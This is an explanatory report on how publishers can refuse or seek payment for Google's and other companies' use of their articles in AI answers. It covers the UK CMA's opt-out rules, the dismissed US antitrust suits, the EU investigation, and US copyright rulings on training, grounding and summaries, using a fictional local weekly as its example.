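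The CMA considered part of this problem. It gave publishers in any country the same right to refuse for UK readers, partly so that traffic wouldn't flow to rivals that couldn't withdraw. But this doesn't help the Courier against rivals that can withdraw but prefer to stay.

The objection is largely right for routine news that many outlets cover. It is weaker when a publisher has something others can't easily replace, such as a columnist, a product test or an investigation that nobody has rewritten yet. Google's answer gets worse without that material, so the publisher's threat to withdraw it may help it negotiate. A publisher may also opt out for reasons other than winning back visits, such as objecting to unpaid use or not wanting an AI answer to garble its reporting, although Google can still garble another outlet's account of it.

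### Whether Google should run a separate crawler

Many publishers wanted the CMA to make Google use one crawler for ordinary search and another for generative AI. That would have let The Courier block the AI crawler and see in its server log what that crawler had tried to fetch. With the control it got instead, it has to trust Google to treat a page differently after copying it. Supporters of separate crawlers also said several of Google's competitors already use them and that they would make compliance easier to monitor.

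Google called separation an extreme remedy that would be costly and disruptive and bring consumers no tangible benefit. Microsoft, which competes with Google in search, also thought it disproportionate. Publishers doubted Google's cost estimates because it already runs several crawlers. The CMA replied that those crawlers are much smaller. It cited figures for May 2025 in which Googlebot accounted for about half of all web crawling, Google's image crawler for 3.3 percent and its other crawlers for 4.3 percent. Two publishers said that a second crawler would add little to the load on their servers, but the CMA found that small costs for each site add up across Google's index.

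The CMA accepted that separate crawlers would be about as effective as the controls, but chose the controls because it expected them to cost materially less. It also rejected the argument that separation would do more to guarantee compliance, since somebody would still have to check what Google did with pages inside its own systems. That objection is reasonable, because Google would still hold a copy of every article Googlebot fetched for search, and publishers couldn't tell from their server logs whether it had been passed to the AI side. But separate crawlers would at least have let publishers check one part of the process themselves.

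### Other demands the CMA turned down

Publishers also asked for separate controls for AI Overviews and AI Mode. They argued that the two work differently and that the prominence of one might make a publisher feel forced to accept the other. Google said that Search is an integrated product. The CMA accepted that separate controls could work but thought they would add complexity, and it had seen no evidence that its aim required them. If AI Overviews send the Courier worthwhile traffic and AI Mode doesn't, the Courier therefore has to stay in both or leave both. It may not even know about the difference, because Google combines the figures.

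The CMA bars Google from getting around a publisher's refusal by, for example, knowingly paying someone else to crawl the site. But Google may use an open-source dataset that contains the same articles, as long as the compilers obtained the content legally. Publishers had told the CMA that the legality of some of these datasets is contested or unclear, so the strength of this condition depends on copyright law.

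Several respondents wanted a formal way to tell Google why they had withdrawn, and a few wanted a complaints process for publishers to get misattributions corrected. Google said the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on its answers already dealt with systematic problems. The CMA thought a special process would be too onerous because Google's index covers several billion websites. It noted that publishers with continuing concerns could withdraw the affected pages.

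Withdrawing a page from AI use is a poor substitute for a correction. If an AI Overview includes a false claim that the Courier accused the contractor of forgery, the Courier wants that claim corrected. Removing its accurate article from the sources might make the next answer worse. Until March 2027, the Courier may also be unable to withdraw a single page without losing that page's search snippet.

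A second UK rule requires a formal process for some disputes. The CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026), imposed on 17 June, requires Google to rank ordinary results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including within AI features. The CMA's *Fair ranking CR notice* requires Google to offer a way to settle disputes with publishers it has manually excluded from its index. Google must also send the CMA details if at least 50 publishers respond to a major ranking change within 30 business days. A dispute process is much cheaper to run for manual exclusions than for misattribution because far fewer publishers are likely to be affected.

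DMG Media, the Daily Mail's publisher, was among those who wanted an opt-in default, with Google having to ask for consent before using any site's content in generative AI. The CMA kept the opt-out and said its rule was independent of the government's continuing work on copyright and AI. An opt-in would have partly solved the problem of rivals, because every site that did nothing would have stayed out. But it would also have removed many useful pages from the answers just because their owners never looked at the setting.

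### Payment terms

The CMA put off the question of payment. DMG Media and the consumer group Which? urged it to speed up work on fair terms. The CMA said it would monitor whether publishers get fair payment and would bring forward further measures "if needed". It will look for signs such as new deals between Google and publishers.

Google may advertise the benefits of staying in, and the CMA's notes allow it to negotiate with publishers over how they use the controls. Google can therefore pay a newspaper to stay. Large publishers could get paid for their work this way, but the Courier could end up worse off, because each rival that Google pays to stay is another source it can use when the Courier leaves.

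## Competition complaints against Google

The UK rule lets publishers refuse AI use of their articles but doesn't get them paid. In the United States and the European Union, publishers have used competition law to seek both the right to refuse and payment. They argue that Google requires them to supply articles for AI answers in order to appear in its search results, and that it can do this only because it dominates search. Three such lawsuits failed in Washington in 2026, and the European Commission was still investigating at the end of October.

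Google handles 89.2 percent of general search queries in the United States, according to *The Government Should Bring the Next Case Against Google for AI* (Singh, 2026), which takes the figure from the US government's case against the company. Until Google introduced the Search generative AI control, a publisher could keep its text out of AI Overviews only by giving up its snippets or leaving Search. Singh calls this a Hobson's choice between losing readers slowly to AI answers and losing them at once. Publishers say this is why Google has never had to offer them payment.

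### What each legal theory requires

A seller ties two products when it sells one only to customers who also take the other, as when a printer maker sells its printers only with its own ink. Under US law, the claimant must show that the products are separate and that the seller forced customers to take the second. The claimant must usually also show that the seller has market power over the first product and that the tie affects a substantial amount of trade in the second. If the Courier were an American paper, it would probably call search traffic the first product, but it would have more trouble naming the second.

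In reciprocal dealing, two firms buy from each other. It can be unlawful if one uses its market power to force the deal on the other. Here Google would supply traffic and the Courier would supply articles. The claimant has to prove an agreement.

Monopolisation is an offence under section 2 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute. The claimant must define a market and show that the defendant has monopoly power in it and gained or kept that power by improper means. If the claim is about leveraging, which means using a monopoly in one market to take over another, US courts require at least a dangerous probability that the defendant will monopolise the second market. A publisher making this claim therefore has to show that Google is close to controlling a market such as online news.

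Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids a dominant company from abusing its position, for example by imposing "unfair purchase or selling prices or other unfair trading conditions". The Commission must prove that Google is dominant and that its terms are unfair. EU courts have asked, among other things, whether a dominant company's terms go further than its legitimate purpose requires.

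| Theory | Main things to prove | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Tying (US) | Two separate products, and customers forced to take the second | Dismissed in all three cases |
| Reciprocal dealing (US) | An agreement to buy from each other | Dismissed in Chegg and Penske |
| Monopolisation or leveraging (US) | Monopoly power in a defined market, or a dangerous probability of it | Dismissed in all three cases |
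| Unfair trading conditions (EU) | Dominance and unfair terms | Under investigation |

### Helena World Chronicle v. Google

Small newspapers brought the first American case. *US judge dismisses Google monopoly claim brought by local publishers* (Tobitt, 2026) describes the plaintiffs as the publisher of the 155-year-old Helena World in Arkansas and a Mississippi company with 25 print newspapers and 22 websites. They sued in 2023 on behalf of themselves and every US online news publisher that Google had indexed since November 2019.

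Judge Amit Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed *Helena World Chronicle, LLC et al. v. Google LLC et al.* on 20 March 2026. He had ruled in 2024 that Google illegally maintained its monopoly in general search, so the publishers didn't have to persuade him that Google dominates search. But he held that they weren't the right plaintiffs to sue over that monopoly.

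A private plaintiff has antitrust standing only if it suffered a loss of the kind the law was meant to prevent, in the market where competition is restrained. The publishers first claimed standing as suppliers of content to search engines. Mehta accepted that suppliers can sometimes sue. A farmer can sue dairies that conspire to pay less for milk, for example. But if one dairy illegally drives its competitors out of the cheese business, a farmer who used to sell to those competitors generally can't sue, because the competitors are the direct victims. The publishers were in the position of the second farmer, because they had argued that with more competition in search they could have bargained with other search engines for better terms. Their lost profits and licensing fees also fell outside the search market, because they suffered those losses as news publishers.

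The publishers also claimed standing as customers who buy search traffic from Google. Mehta objected that traffic could not be both what they bought and what Google gave them in exchange for their articles. More importantly, they had not described any agreement to buy it, and they had called themselves "unwitting suppliers", which is hard to reconcile with having made a deal.

The publishers' claim about online news failed because their figures did not support the market share they alleged. They alleged that Google had 66 percent of the online news market because Google and YouTube received 66 percent of visits to what they called the top 215 news sites, about 768 billion visits in a year. Mehta called the inference "utterly fanciful" because it counted someone watching an old music video on YouTube as a news reader. It also seemed to leave out visits through news apps.

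The publishers replied that Google's lead was so large that it would still dominate after a correction for visits that weren't for news. That depends on what share of each site's visits were for news. If a tenth of the visits to Google and YouTube were for news, compared with half of those to the other sites, Google's share would be 28 percent. The publishers gave the court no figures to rule this out. They had also conceded that it is relatively easy to enter the online news market, and a company can't usually hold a monopoly for long when competitors can enter easily.

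### Why Mehta found no tie

The publishers' complaint named search traffic as the first product in the tie and news content for AI use as the second. In a tie, the customer buys both products, but by the publishers' own account, they received traffic from Google and supplied news content in return. Mehta described this as a single exchange and held that it was not tying, whether or not Google had coerced the publishers.

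In their response to Google's motion, the publishers said the second product they had meant was AI Overviews. A plaintiff can't rewrite its complaint in such a response, but Mehta explained why the new version would fail too. US courts treat two products as separate if enough customers want them separately for a firm to sell them that way efficiently. Mehta found it hard to imagine people wanting one type of search result apart from the search engine. He reasoned that if AI Overviews were a separate product, every other kind of result Google displays might be one too.

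This test is a problem for publishers because it depends on what searchers want, not on how publishers see the use of their work. To the Courier, a link that brings in a reader and a summary that replaces the visit are very different uses of its article. Google's new control distinguishes between the two, but that doesn't show that searchers want to get them from different companies.

Mehta thought the Gemini chatbot might well be a separate product, but the publishers bought nothing from Gemini and complained that it took away their readers, so this still wasn't a tie.

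Mehta added in a footnote that the arrangement might not harm competition. Nobody had alleged that it kept news content from Google's rivals, and Bing and DuckDuckGo could acquire the same articles. I think this understates Google's advantage over its AI rivals, whose crawlers publishers can block without much harm to their business. But the publishers hadn't made this argument, and he had to rule on what they had alleged.

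The publishers had also challenged Google's purchases of Android, YouTube and the AI company DeepMind, the latest of which was in 2014. Mehta held that this challenge came too late because the limit for damages is four years. The orders the publishers had requested included one letting them leave AI Overviews without dropping in the search results. The CMA imposed much the same requirement in the UK less than three months after his ruling.

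Andrew Bagley, the Helena paper's publisher and co-owner, lost "at least in round one" (Dudley, 2026, *Publishers lose Google case, for now*).

### Chegg and Penske

Two larger companies sued next. Chegg, an education technology company, filed in early 2025, and Penske Media, which owns Rolling Stone, Variety and Billboard, filed that September. Both relied heavily on reciprocal dealing, which seemed to better fit the exchange of articles for traffic that Mehta later described in *Helena*.

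Google replied that there had been no deal of any kind. It argued that it collects pages publishers choose to make available, according to MLex's *Google moves to dismiss Chegg’s US antitrust claims over AI answers* (2025). It made the same argument against Penske. PYMNTS, a business news site, reported that Google also said publishers were free to block indexing and that it did not guarantee any level of traffic to sites that stayed indexed.

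Judge Mehta dismissed the Chegg and Penske antitrust suits against Google on 30 September 2026, writing that the claims "fail to get out of the starting gate" (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Judge dismisses Chegg, Penske antitrust suits over Google AI Overviews*). The companies had alleged only that they expected Google to send them traffic if they made their content available for free. "But an expectation is not an agreement," he wrote. "It is simply how a general search engine works" (Rao, 2026, *Are AI Overviews killing websites?*).

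The companies could have shown an agreement by pointing to negotiated terms, commitments or messages in which both sides accepted a bargain. According to *Google AI Overview Lawsuit Dismissed* (Schwartz, 2026), they had alleged none of these. The best evidence of a bargain in the *Helena* complaint was a remark by a Google News manager, who spoke of a "balance" between what Google gains from indexing and "the benefit we give to publishers in the form of traffic". But two businesses can benefit each other without having agreed to anything.

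The ruling is hard to fault on the facts alleged, but it means that publishers may find it harder to prove an agreement when the relationship is more one-sided. A company with enough power can offer its terms as take-it-or-leave-it, which leaves a plaintiff with no negotiations to point to. Section 2 of the Sherman Act covers companies that act alone, but it requires the plaintiff to define a market and prove monopoly power or something close to it.

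Mehta also rejected Chegg and Penske's attempted monopolisation claims because he found their market definition too vague, as 久遠 (2026) reported in *グーグルのAI Overviews訴訟、米連邦地裁がCheggとPenske Mediaの請求を却下*. He rejected their tying claims as well. According to Singh, he reasoned that Google doesn't promise publishers a particular amount of traffic in return for their content, and he again treated Search and its AI features as one product. He did not examine their state-law claims, which usually leaves plaintiffs free to bring them in state court.

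### What Mehta said about harm

In the passage Schwartz quotes, Mehta wrote that the court "does not treat Plaintiffs’ alleged harms lightly" and was not "unsympathetic to the situation publishers now find themselves in". He referred to journalists, educators and other creators "whose content Google takes and repurposes without compensation". He did not find that publishers were unharmed, but he suggested that Congress or regulators might be better placed than antitrust law to deal with the problem.

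Jason Kint, who runs the American publishers' group Digital Content Next, pointed to those words and said that Mehta continued to recognise the harm while the legal route had closed. Mehta did express sympathy, but his remarks have limited legal value. He was ruling on untested allegations, so the remarks don't establish how much Google's AI features cost publishers. All three cases also ended before the plaintiffs could use the courts to demand Google's internal documents about AI Overviews.

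### Whether the American cases can continue

The order in *Helena* was final, so the publishers could appeal. Private parties normally have 30 days to do so. That deadline would have passed in April for *Helena* and at the end of October for the other two cases, if their judgments were final. The press does not seem to have reported any appeal or amended complaint by early December 2026, although it can miss a short court filing.

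Singh argues that the rulings rejected particular theories and left others open. She proposes treating Google as a monopsonist, a buyer so dominant that sellers have no alternative. In her view, Google acquires articles for search indexing and, separately, for AI training and grounding. Google would then be abusing its power as a buyer by taking articles for indexing only from publishers that also supply them for AI training and grounding.

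This avoids some of the problems in *Helena*. It no longer matters that Google is on the buying side, and the two uses of an article can be distinct even if searchers see one product. AI companies also pay some publishers for AI use, while search engines have generally indexed pages for free, which suggests that the two uses have different values. Standing is also somewhat easier to establish, because a seller can sue buyers who conspire to hold down the price they pay it. But Google acted alone, so a court would have to extend that reasoning. The plaintiff would still need to define the market in which Google buys and show that Google made one use a condition of the other.

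That last point is harder to prove about Google's current conduct, because publishers can now leave AI Overviews and stay in Search. A plaintiff could still seek damages for earlier years. Singh thinks the government's antitrust agencies are better equipped than private plaintiffs to bring such a novel case, and the government would not have to meet the standing requirement for private antitrust suits.

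The 2024 finding that Google has an illegal search monopoly is under appeal. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reported that the Department of Justice and Google jointly asked for oral argument on their cross-appeals as soon as 9 December. If the finding were overturned, American publishers would lose the part of their argument that has so far been easiest to make.

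### The complaints in Brussels

The Independent Publishers Alliance complained to the European Commission in a document dated 30 June 2025. Its partners were the Movement for an Open Web, whose members include publishers and advertisers, and Foxglove, a British legal campaign group. They objected that publishers couldn't opt out of Google's AI Overviews without disappearing from ordinary search results. They also asked for interim measures, which are temporary orders to prevent serious harm while a case continues.

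The European Commission opened a formal investigation into Google on 9 December 2025. According to the Commission's *Commission opens investigation into possible anticompetitive conduct by Google*, it is examining whether Google imposes unfair terms on publishers and creators, and whether it gives itself privileged access to their content, putting rival AI developers at a disadvantage. Loyens & Loeff's *Formal investigation and alleged anti-competitive practices* explains that the Commission is concerned that Google may have used publishers' content in AI Overviews and AI Mode without appropriate payment, and may have given them no way to refuse without losing access to Search.

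The investigation also covers YouTube. People who upload videos there must let Google use their data for purposes that include training AI models, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU to probe Google’s use of content for AI*. The Commission stressed that opening an investigation doesn't prejudge the outcome.

In the summer of 2026 the Commission sent publishers a questionnaire about Google's new opt-out, with answers due by 28 August. Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use* that the replies might decide whether the opt-out is enough. Most publishers in the EU couldn't try the setting until 31 August, three days after the deadline.

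French publishers have complained in France and in Brussels. In August 2026, French daily newspapers filed a complaint with the national competition authority (Euronews, *Google AI summaries*, 2026). Their trade association wanted the authority to make Google pay for AI Overviews, a request that echoed a July ruling against Meta (Stanciuc, *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay*, 2026).

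Five other French groups (CPA, FNPS, GESTE, SEPM and SPIIL) followed with a complaint to the Commission dated 29 October. They include the trade bodies for magazines, the specialist press and independent online news. Burnod (2026) reported in *Google AI Overview* that the complaint covers both AI Overviews and AI Mode. Rijo (2026) reported in *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* that the groups added evidence from the French launch of 22 July to the existing investigation.

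That evidence could be useful because the Commission can compare publishers' positions before and after a known date. But the traffic figures from France are mixed, and Google will probably say so. The groups may do better to focus on the terms Google offered. French publishers could use the new control 40 days after AI Overviews launched in their market, while German publishers waited about 17 months after the launch there in March 2025.

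### Why EU law may treat the same facts differently

Under Article 102, the Commission can rule against Google if Google is dominant and imposed unfair terms on publishers, even if the two sides never negotiated an agreement. The lack of a bargain defeated the reciprocal dealing claims in Washington, but it could help the Commission because it suggests that publishers had no say in the terms.

Google's position as the buyer is also less of a problem under EU law, because Article 102 expressly mentions unfair purchase prices. US courts are generally much less willing to condemn a monopolist just because its prices are unfair. The Sherman Act mainly covers how a company gains or protects its power, whereas a company can also break EU law by exploiting power it gained lawfully. An EU complaint by the Courier that Google paid too little for its fire-door story would at least describe a recognised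 kind of abuse.

The rules on separate products may matter less in the EU too. EU law also requires two products for tying, so Mehta's reasoning about AI Overviews could weaken a tying claim there. But the Commission can consider whether the terms of a single service are unfair without having to identify two products.

The Commission is also a public authority, so it doesn't need the standing that the Helena publishers lacked. It can demand documents and data from Google, including the experiments that would show how AI Overviews affect clicks. This power may be the biggest practical difference from the American cases, where the plaintiffs had to make their allegations convincing before they could see any of Google's evidence.

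The Commission still has a difficult case to prove. Cases about unfair prices and terms are rarer than those about excluding competitors, partly because regulators struggle to say what a fair price would have been. Search engines have long indexed articles without paying, so Google can argue that zero is the normal price. Publishers can answer that they used to get visits in return and that other AI companies pay for this use. But a few private deals with large publishers don't establish what Google should have paid a small one.

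The theory of privileged access, that Google gets material for its AI that competitors can't get on similar terms, depends less on finding a fair price. Publishers could withhold articles from OpenAI until it paid, but until this year they had no similar leverage over Google. The Commission would still need to show that this difference put rivals at a real disadvantage, and ChatGPT's popularity will make that harder.

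### Google's defence

When the Commission opened its case, Google replied that the complaint risked stifling innovation in a market that was more competitive than ever. Google is partly right about competition, since people now take many questions to chatbots such as ChatGPT. But chatbots send publishers few visits, so a publisher may still depend on Google Search.

Google's argument that publishers are free to leave succeeded in Washington because it helped show that there was no agreement. The argument is less persuasive under EU law, where the Commission will want to know what publishers would lose by leaving.

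The new opt-out is therefore Google's best defence for the period since 31 August. It directly addresses the Commission's concern that publishers couldn't refuse AI use without losing visibility in Search. It does less about payment, and it doesn't excuse any earlier abuse. The Commission could accept binding promises from Google to keep or improve the control and close the case without deciding whether Google broke the law. That would suit publishers who mainly want to refuse AI use, but it might do little for those who want payment.

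If the Commission instead finds an abuse, it can fine Google up to 10 percent of its worldwide annual revenue. The fine would go to the EU budget, so publishers would have to sue in national courts for their own losses, although they could rely on the Commission's decision to prove the abuse. They may have to wait years. The Commission opened its case about Google's treatment of rival shopping services in 2010 and imposed a fine in 2017, and the EU's highest court didn't reject Google's final appeal until 2024.

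## Copyright in AI answers under US law

In a copyright claim, a publisher has to show that it owns the article and that the AI company copied protected parts of it. It doesn't have to prove an agreement, define a market or show monopoly power, requirements the American competition cases failed to meet. The company can then plead fair use, a defence that allows some copying without permission. Courts decide whether it applies by weighing four factors set by statute.

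Copyright protects a reporter's expression but not the facts reported. Perplexity's *Consolidated Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motions to Dismiss* (2026), filed against The New York Times and the Chicago Tribune, opens by quoting the US Supreme Court's statement in *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991) that "no author may copyright his ideas or the facts he narrates." The Court also held in *Feist* that hard work in collecting facts earns no copyright protection, so the four months that the Courier's reporter spent on the fire doors would not strengthen a copyright claim.

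### One paragraph and three rewrites

A British weekly can sue in the United States over copying that happens there, so the Courier will still do as an example. Suppose its story begins:

> For two years, parents at Eastholme's eleven schools have seen green stickers on the fire doors marking them as checked. The checks never took place, though the council was invoiced for them and paid £410,000. At Mill Lane Primary, a mop holds open the door beside the infants' cloakroom.

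An AI service could answer the parent with the bare facts:

> Eastholme's council spent £410,000 on fire-door inspections at eleven schools, but the inspections never took place. One school, Mill Lane Primary, has a fire door propped open.

It could paraphrase closely:

For two years, parents at eleven Eastholme schools have seen green labels certifying fire doors that nobody had checked. The council got only paperwork for its £410,000. At Mill Lane Primary, a mop keeps the door by the infants' cloakroom from closing.

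Or it could repeat the text almost word for word:

> The council was invoiced for inspections of the fire doors in Eastholme's eleven schools and paid £410,000, but nobody inspected them. For two years, the doors have had green stickers showing parents that they had been checked.

A court would first set aside what copyright doesn't protect, including facts such as the sum, the number of schools and the missing inspections. It would then compare the wording, the choice of details and the order in which the reporter arranged them.

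An AI answer that gives only the facts from an article shares almost nothing with it that copyright protects, so the answer doesn't infringe. It can also tell a reader most of what she wanted to know.

The near-verbatim answer plainly copies expression. The AI company could argue that it took very little, since the Courier's opening paragraph makes up 48 of the article's 1,800 words, but that argument is risky. In *Harper & Row v. Nation* (1985), the Supreme Court ruled against a magazine that had taken about 300 words from Gerald Ford's unpublished memoirs, partly because they came from the heart of the book.

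The paraphrase is the hard case because it repeats few of the Courier's phrases but keeps the stickers, the abrupt denial and the mop in the same order. The company would correctly argue that the stickers and the mop are facts too, so the Courier would have to rely on the reporter's decision to begin with the stickers and end with the mop. That argument has some support from *Nihon Keizai Shimbun v. Comline* (1999), in which the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, held that most of a company's English abstracts of Japanese news articles infringed because they followed the originals so closely.

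### Training, grounding and the answer

The answer is the last of several copies of the article. The company also copied the article as source material for the answer, and may have copied it earlier to train a model.

| Act | What the company copies | Who sees the copy | Usual defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Whole articles, often a whole archive | Nobody outside the company | Fair use, because the model learns patterns from the text |
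| Grounding | Whole articles, for an index and then for the model to read | Nobody outside the company | Fair use, because the service extracts free facts, or an implied licence |
| The answer | Whatever wording the model repeats | The person who asked | It contains only facts, or the user made the copy |

A court can reach different results on training, on copying an article to write an answer, and on the answer itself. The bare-facts answer about the fire doors is lawful in itself, but the service copied the Courier's whole article to write it, and that copy needs its own justification. A company that wins on training also hasn't shown that it may reproduce articles in its answers. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, drew a similar distinction in the OpenAI litigation in October 2026, arguing that training ChatGPT's models was probably fair use but that fetching web pages and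 reproducing them in answers probably was not (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

### What the Cohere ruling decided about summaries

The leading ruling on news summaries is *Advance Local Media v. Cohere* (13 November 2025), the same ruling in which Judge Colleen McMahon let trade mark claims over invented articles go ahead. Tobitt (2025) reports in *News publishers win first round of copyright claim against AI start-up Cohere* that fourteen news and magazine publishers sued in February 2025. They alleged that Cohere's models produced "substitutive summaries", which are close enough to an article, or full enough, to replace reading it.

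Cohere asked McMahon to dismiss the claim about its summaries and left its defence of training for later. It argued that the summaries put unprotected facts into new sentences and differed from the articles in tone, style, length and structure. McMahon accepted that copyright does not protect the facts, but she found that the publishers had plausibly alleged that Cohere copied the way their articles presented them. According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary, *Advanced Local Media LLC v. Cohere Inc* (2025), she relied on 75 examples filed by the publishers. Fifty contained allegedly verbatim copying, and the other 25 mixed copied text with close paraphrase. Some outputs repeated several paragraphs in full. She declined to set a minimum amount of copying below which a claim must fail.

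The ruling is narrower than the phrase "substitutive summaries" suggests. All 75 examples included copied wording, so McMahon did not have to decide whether a summary infringes if it follows an article's structure without repeating any of its sentences. *Reflections on Judge McMahon's denial of partial motion to dismiss*, a post on the AI copyright blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, calls Cohere's argument almost frivolous given the examples and suggests that Cohere may have had in mind other summaries that copied less.

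Because McMahon was ruling only on allegations, she also left open whether fair use excuses Cohere and how often ordinary customers receive such text. The publishers' investigators had produced the examples, and Cohere said they broke its terms of service to do so. McMahon did not think it mattered yet how the examples were obtained, but it will at trial, because an output that only a determined investigator can obtain takes few readers away from the publishers.

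Another judge, Sidney Stein, who is hearing the news cases against OpenAI, had already dismissed a claim over news summaries in April 2025. The Center for Investigative Reporting, a non-profit newsroom, had objected to what it called abridgments of its articles. The examples were bullet-point summaries that shared the articles' facts but little of their style or sentence structure. In October 2025 Stein let novelists pursue a claim over ChatGPT's plot summaries. The difference makes sense, because copyright can protect a plot that a novelist invented but not facts that a newspaper reported, such as the missing inspections in the Courier's story.

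### The news cases against OpenAI and Microsoft

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. Judge Stein is hearing its case together with those of the Daily News and its sister papers, the Center for Investigative Reporting, The Intercept and Ziff Davis. In one order, Stein dismissed Ziff Davis's claim over robots.txt but let claims over ChatGPT's outputs continue, as Barry Sookman's *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling* (2025) explains.

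The publishers say that the companies copied 10.8 million works. US law sets minimum damages of $750 for each infringed work if the owner registered it in time, which would come to $8.1 billion. For wilful infringement, a court can award up to $150,000 per work. OpenAI disputes the ownership and registration of millions of the articles and denies that damages should be counted per article. The Courier could claim these per-work damages only if it had registered its story with the US Copyright Office, usually before the infringement began. Otherwise it would have to prove what it lost or what the company gained.

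In autumn 2026 both sides asked Stein for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial on points where the important facts aren't in dispute. In a motion filed on 4 September, the publishers asked him to rule that the companies infringed copyright by acquiring the publishers' articles, training on them, grounding answers in them and trading them, according to *News publishers' summary-judgment brief alleges Microsoft sold OpenAI a copy* (2026) from PayAuthors, a site that tracks copyright cases against AI companies.

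The publishers allege that Microsoft gave OpenAI a copy of its Bing search index between 2019 and 2022, then secretly ran a crawler for OpenAI. They also say that an OpenAI researcher told co-founder Greg Brockman about "a hack to get ...", and that OpenAI's software stripped copyright notices from more than 99 percent of the articles at issue. Removing such notices can be a separate offence under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. Judge Stein has not ruled on these allegations.

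OpenAI replied on 23 October that the publishers had confused training with web browsing, the feature that lets ChatGPT discuss current news. It said it had used a blocklist to filter out the publishers' domains and had not bypassed paywalls, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim reproductions in a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, or about one in 830,000. That rate is very low, but a billion conversations would still contain about 1,200. The count covers only verbatim text, so it doesn't measure how often ChatGPT closely paraphrases articles.

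Separating training from browsing helps OpenAI defend its models, but a win on training would then do little to protect the answers that compete most directly with new reporting. Stein may not settle that issue soon. In their own motion, the publishers press their claims over grounding and outputs only against Microsoft for now, because their separate motion for sanctions against OpenAI is pending.

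On training, the publishers argue that the companies copied articles to deliver news to readers, which is the publishers' own purpose. They also say that the companies' own experts admitted that the models didn't need news articles to learn to generalise, as reported in PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). This matters because the Supreme Court held in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023) that someone who copies a work for much the same purpose as the original needs a particular reason for copying it. But arguing that the models could do without news could hurt the publishers later, because the companies will say that a licence to train on it is therefore worth very little.

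The parties were still waiting for a ruling on 2 November 2026, according to Rijo.

### What other courts have said about training

In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled in cases brought by book authors that training AI models on their books was fair use on the evidence before them. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup called the training "spectacularly" transformative, meaning that it gave the books a very different purpose, but he refused to excuse Anthropic for building a library of pirated copies. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had offered too little evidence of harm. He said that in many cases AI companies would need to pay, because their models could flood the market with competing works.

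On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit became the first appeal court to rule on AI training. It held that Ross Intelligence, a legal research start-up, had infringed Thomson Reuters's copyright by using headnotes from its Westlaw service to develop a competing search tool. Headnotes are short summaries of the points of law in a judgment.

The case resembles a dispute over news because nobody owns the text of a judgment, just as nobody owns the facts in the Courier's story. The court still protected the headnotes, which summarize judgments, and Ross lost even though it never showed them to its users. A publisher could use this ruling to challenge the copying involved in grounding, even where the answer contains only facts.

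The Third Circuit's decision doesn't bind Stein, whose court is in the Second Circuit. The judges also stressed that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'* reported that they called it an "ordinary copyright case" about a rival product. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises their treatment of merger, the rule that copyright doesn't protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea. That rule matters for news because there are only so many ways to write that a council paid for inspections that never happened.

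### The implied licence

OpenAI and Microsoft also argue that they had an implied licence, which is permission that a court infers from a publisher's conduct. The argument worked for Google's search engine in *Field v. Google* (2006), where a federal court in Nevada held that a writer had permitted Google to show stored copies of his pages because he knew how to refuse by adding a tag to them and chose not to.

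The news publishers answer that copyright is not an "opt out" system, and that they did object, through their terms of use, by blocking bots and by suing. That reply is strong for the period after a publisher began blocking and weaker for earlier years, when few site owners had heard of AI crawlers. But a publisher can hardly have agreed to a use it didn't know about, and letting a search engine index a page in return for visits isn't the same as letting a chatbot answer from it.

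A robots.txt file may therefore be more useful here, as evidence that the publisher refused permission, than it was to Ziff Davis. The Courier's file disallows GPTBot, which would make it hard for OpenAI to claim permission to train on pages that GPTBot fetched. But the file also allows OAI-SearchBot across the whole site, which OpenAI could reasonably treat as permission to use the articles in ChatGPT's search answers.

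### The US government's brief

The Department of Justice took OpenAI's side on training on 1 September 2026 in a statement of interest, a brief the government files in a case it isn't a party to. In the text published as The Intercept's *Intercept Copyright Lawsuit* (2026), the government argues that training uses an article to learn statistical patterns, reveals nothing to the public and so can't substitute for the original. It also rejects Chhabria's theory of market dilution. It compares a model to the young Joan Didion, who typed out Hemingway's stories to learn how his sentences worked, and says that under Chhabria's theory she would have owed Hemingway damages whenever she published.

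The comparison is weak on scale, which was Chhabria's concern, because Didion could not produce articles for a billion people. But the government has a good legal point, since copyright has never protected a writer from competition by people who learned from her work without copying it.

It also argues on economic grounds that licence fees might leave AI training to the few companies rich enough to pay, and that most of the money would go to old media companies with large archives. A weekly with four reporters would indeed earn little from a fee based on the number of articles.

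The publishers asked Stein to give the brief "no weight at all". They argued that the government filed it before the parties had submitted their evidence, and that it does not engage with the Copyright Office's May 2025 report on AI training, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to give the Justice Department's fair-use statement* (2026). The brief does mention the report, in a footnote that calls its support for market dilution threadbare. Stein doesn't have to defer to the brief or the report.

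In its brief, the government argues only about training and accepts that an output may not be transformative if the model reconstructs a protected work. It also observes that publishers can sell AI companies access to real-time and paywalled articles whether or not training is fair use. Publishers can quote that observation as evidence of a market for grounding.

### The four factors applied to a grounded answer

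Suppose the parent receives the close paraphrase and the Courier sues. If a court finds that the paraphrase copies protected expression, it will have to weigh the four fair use factors for both the answer and the copy of the article that the service made to write it.

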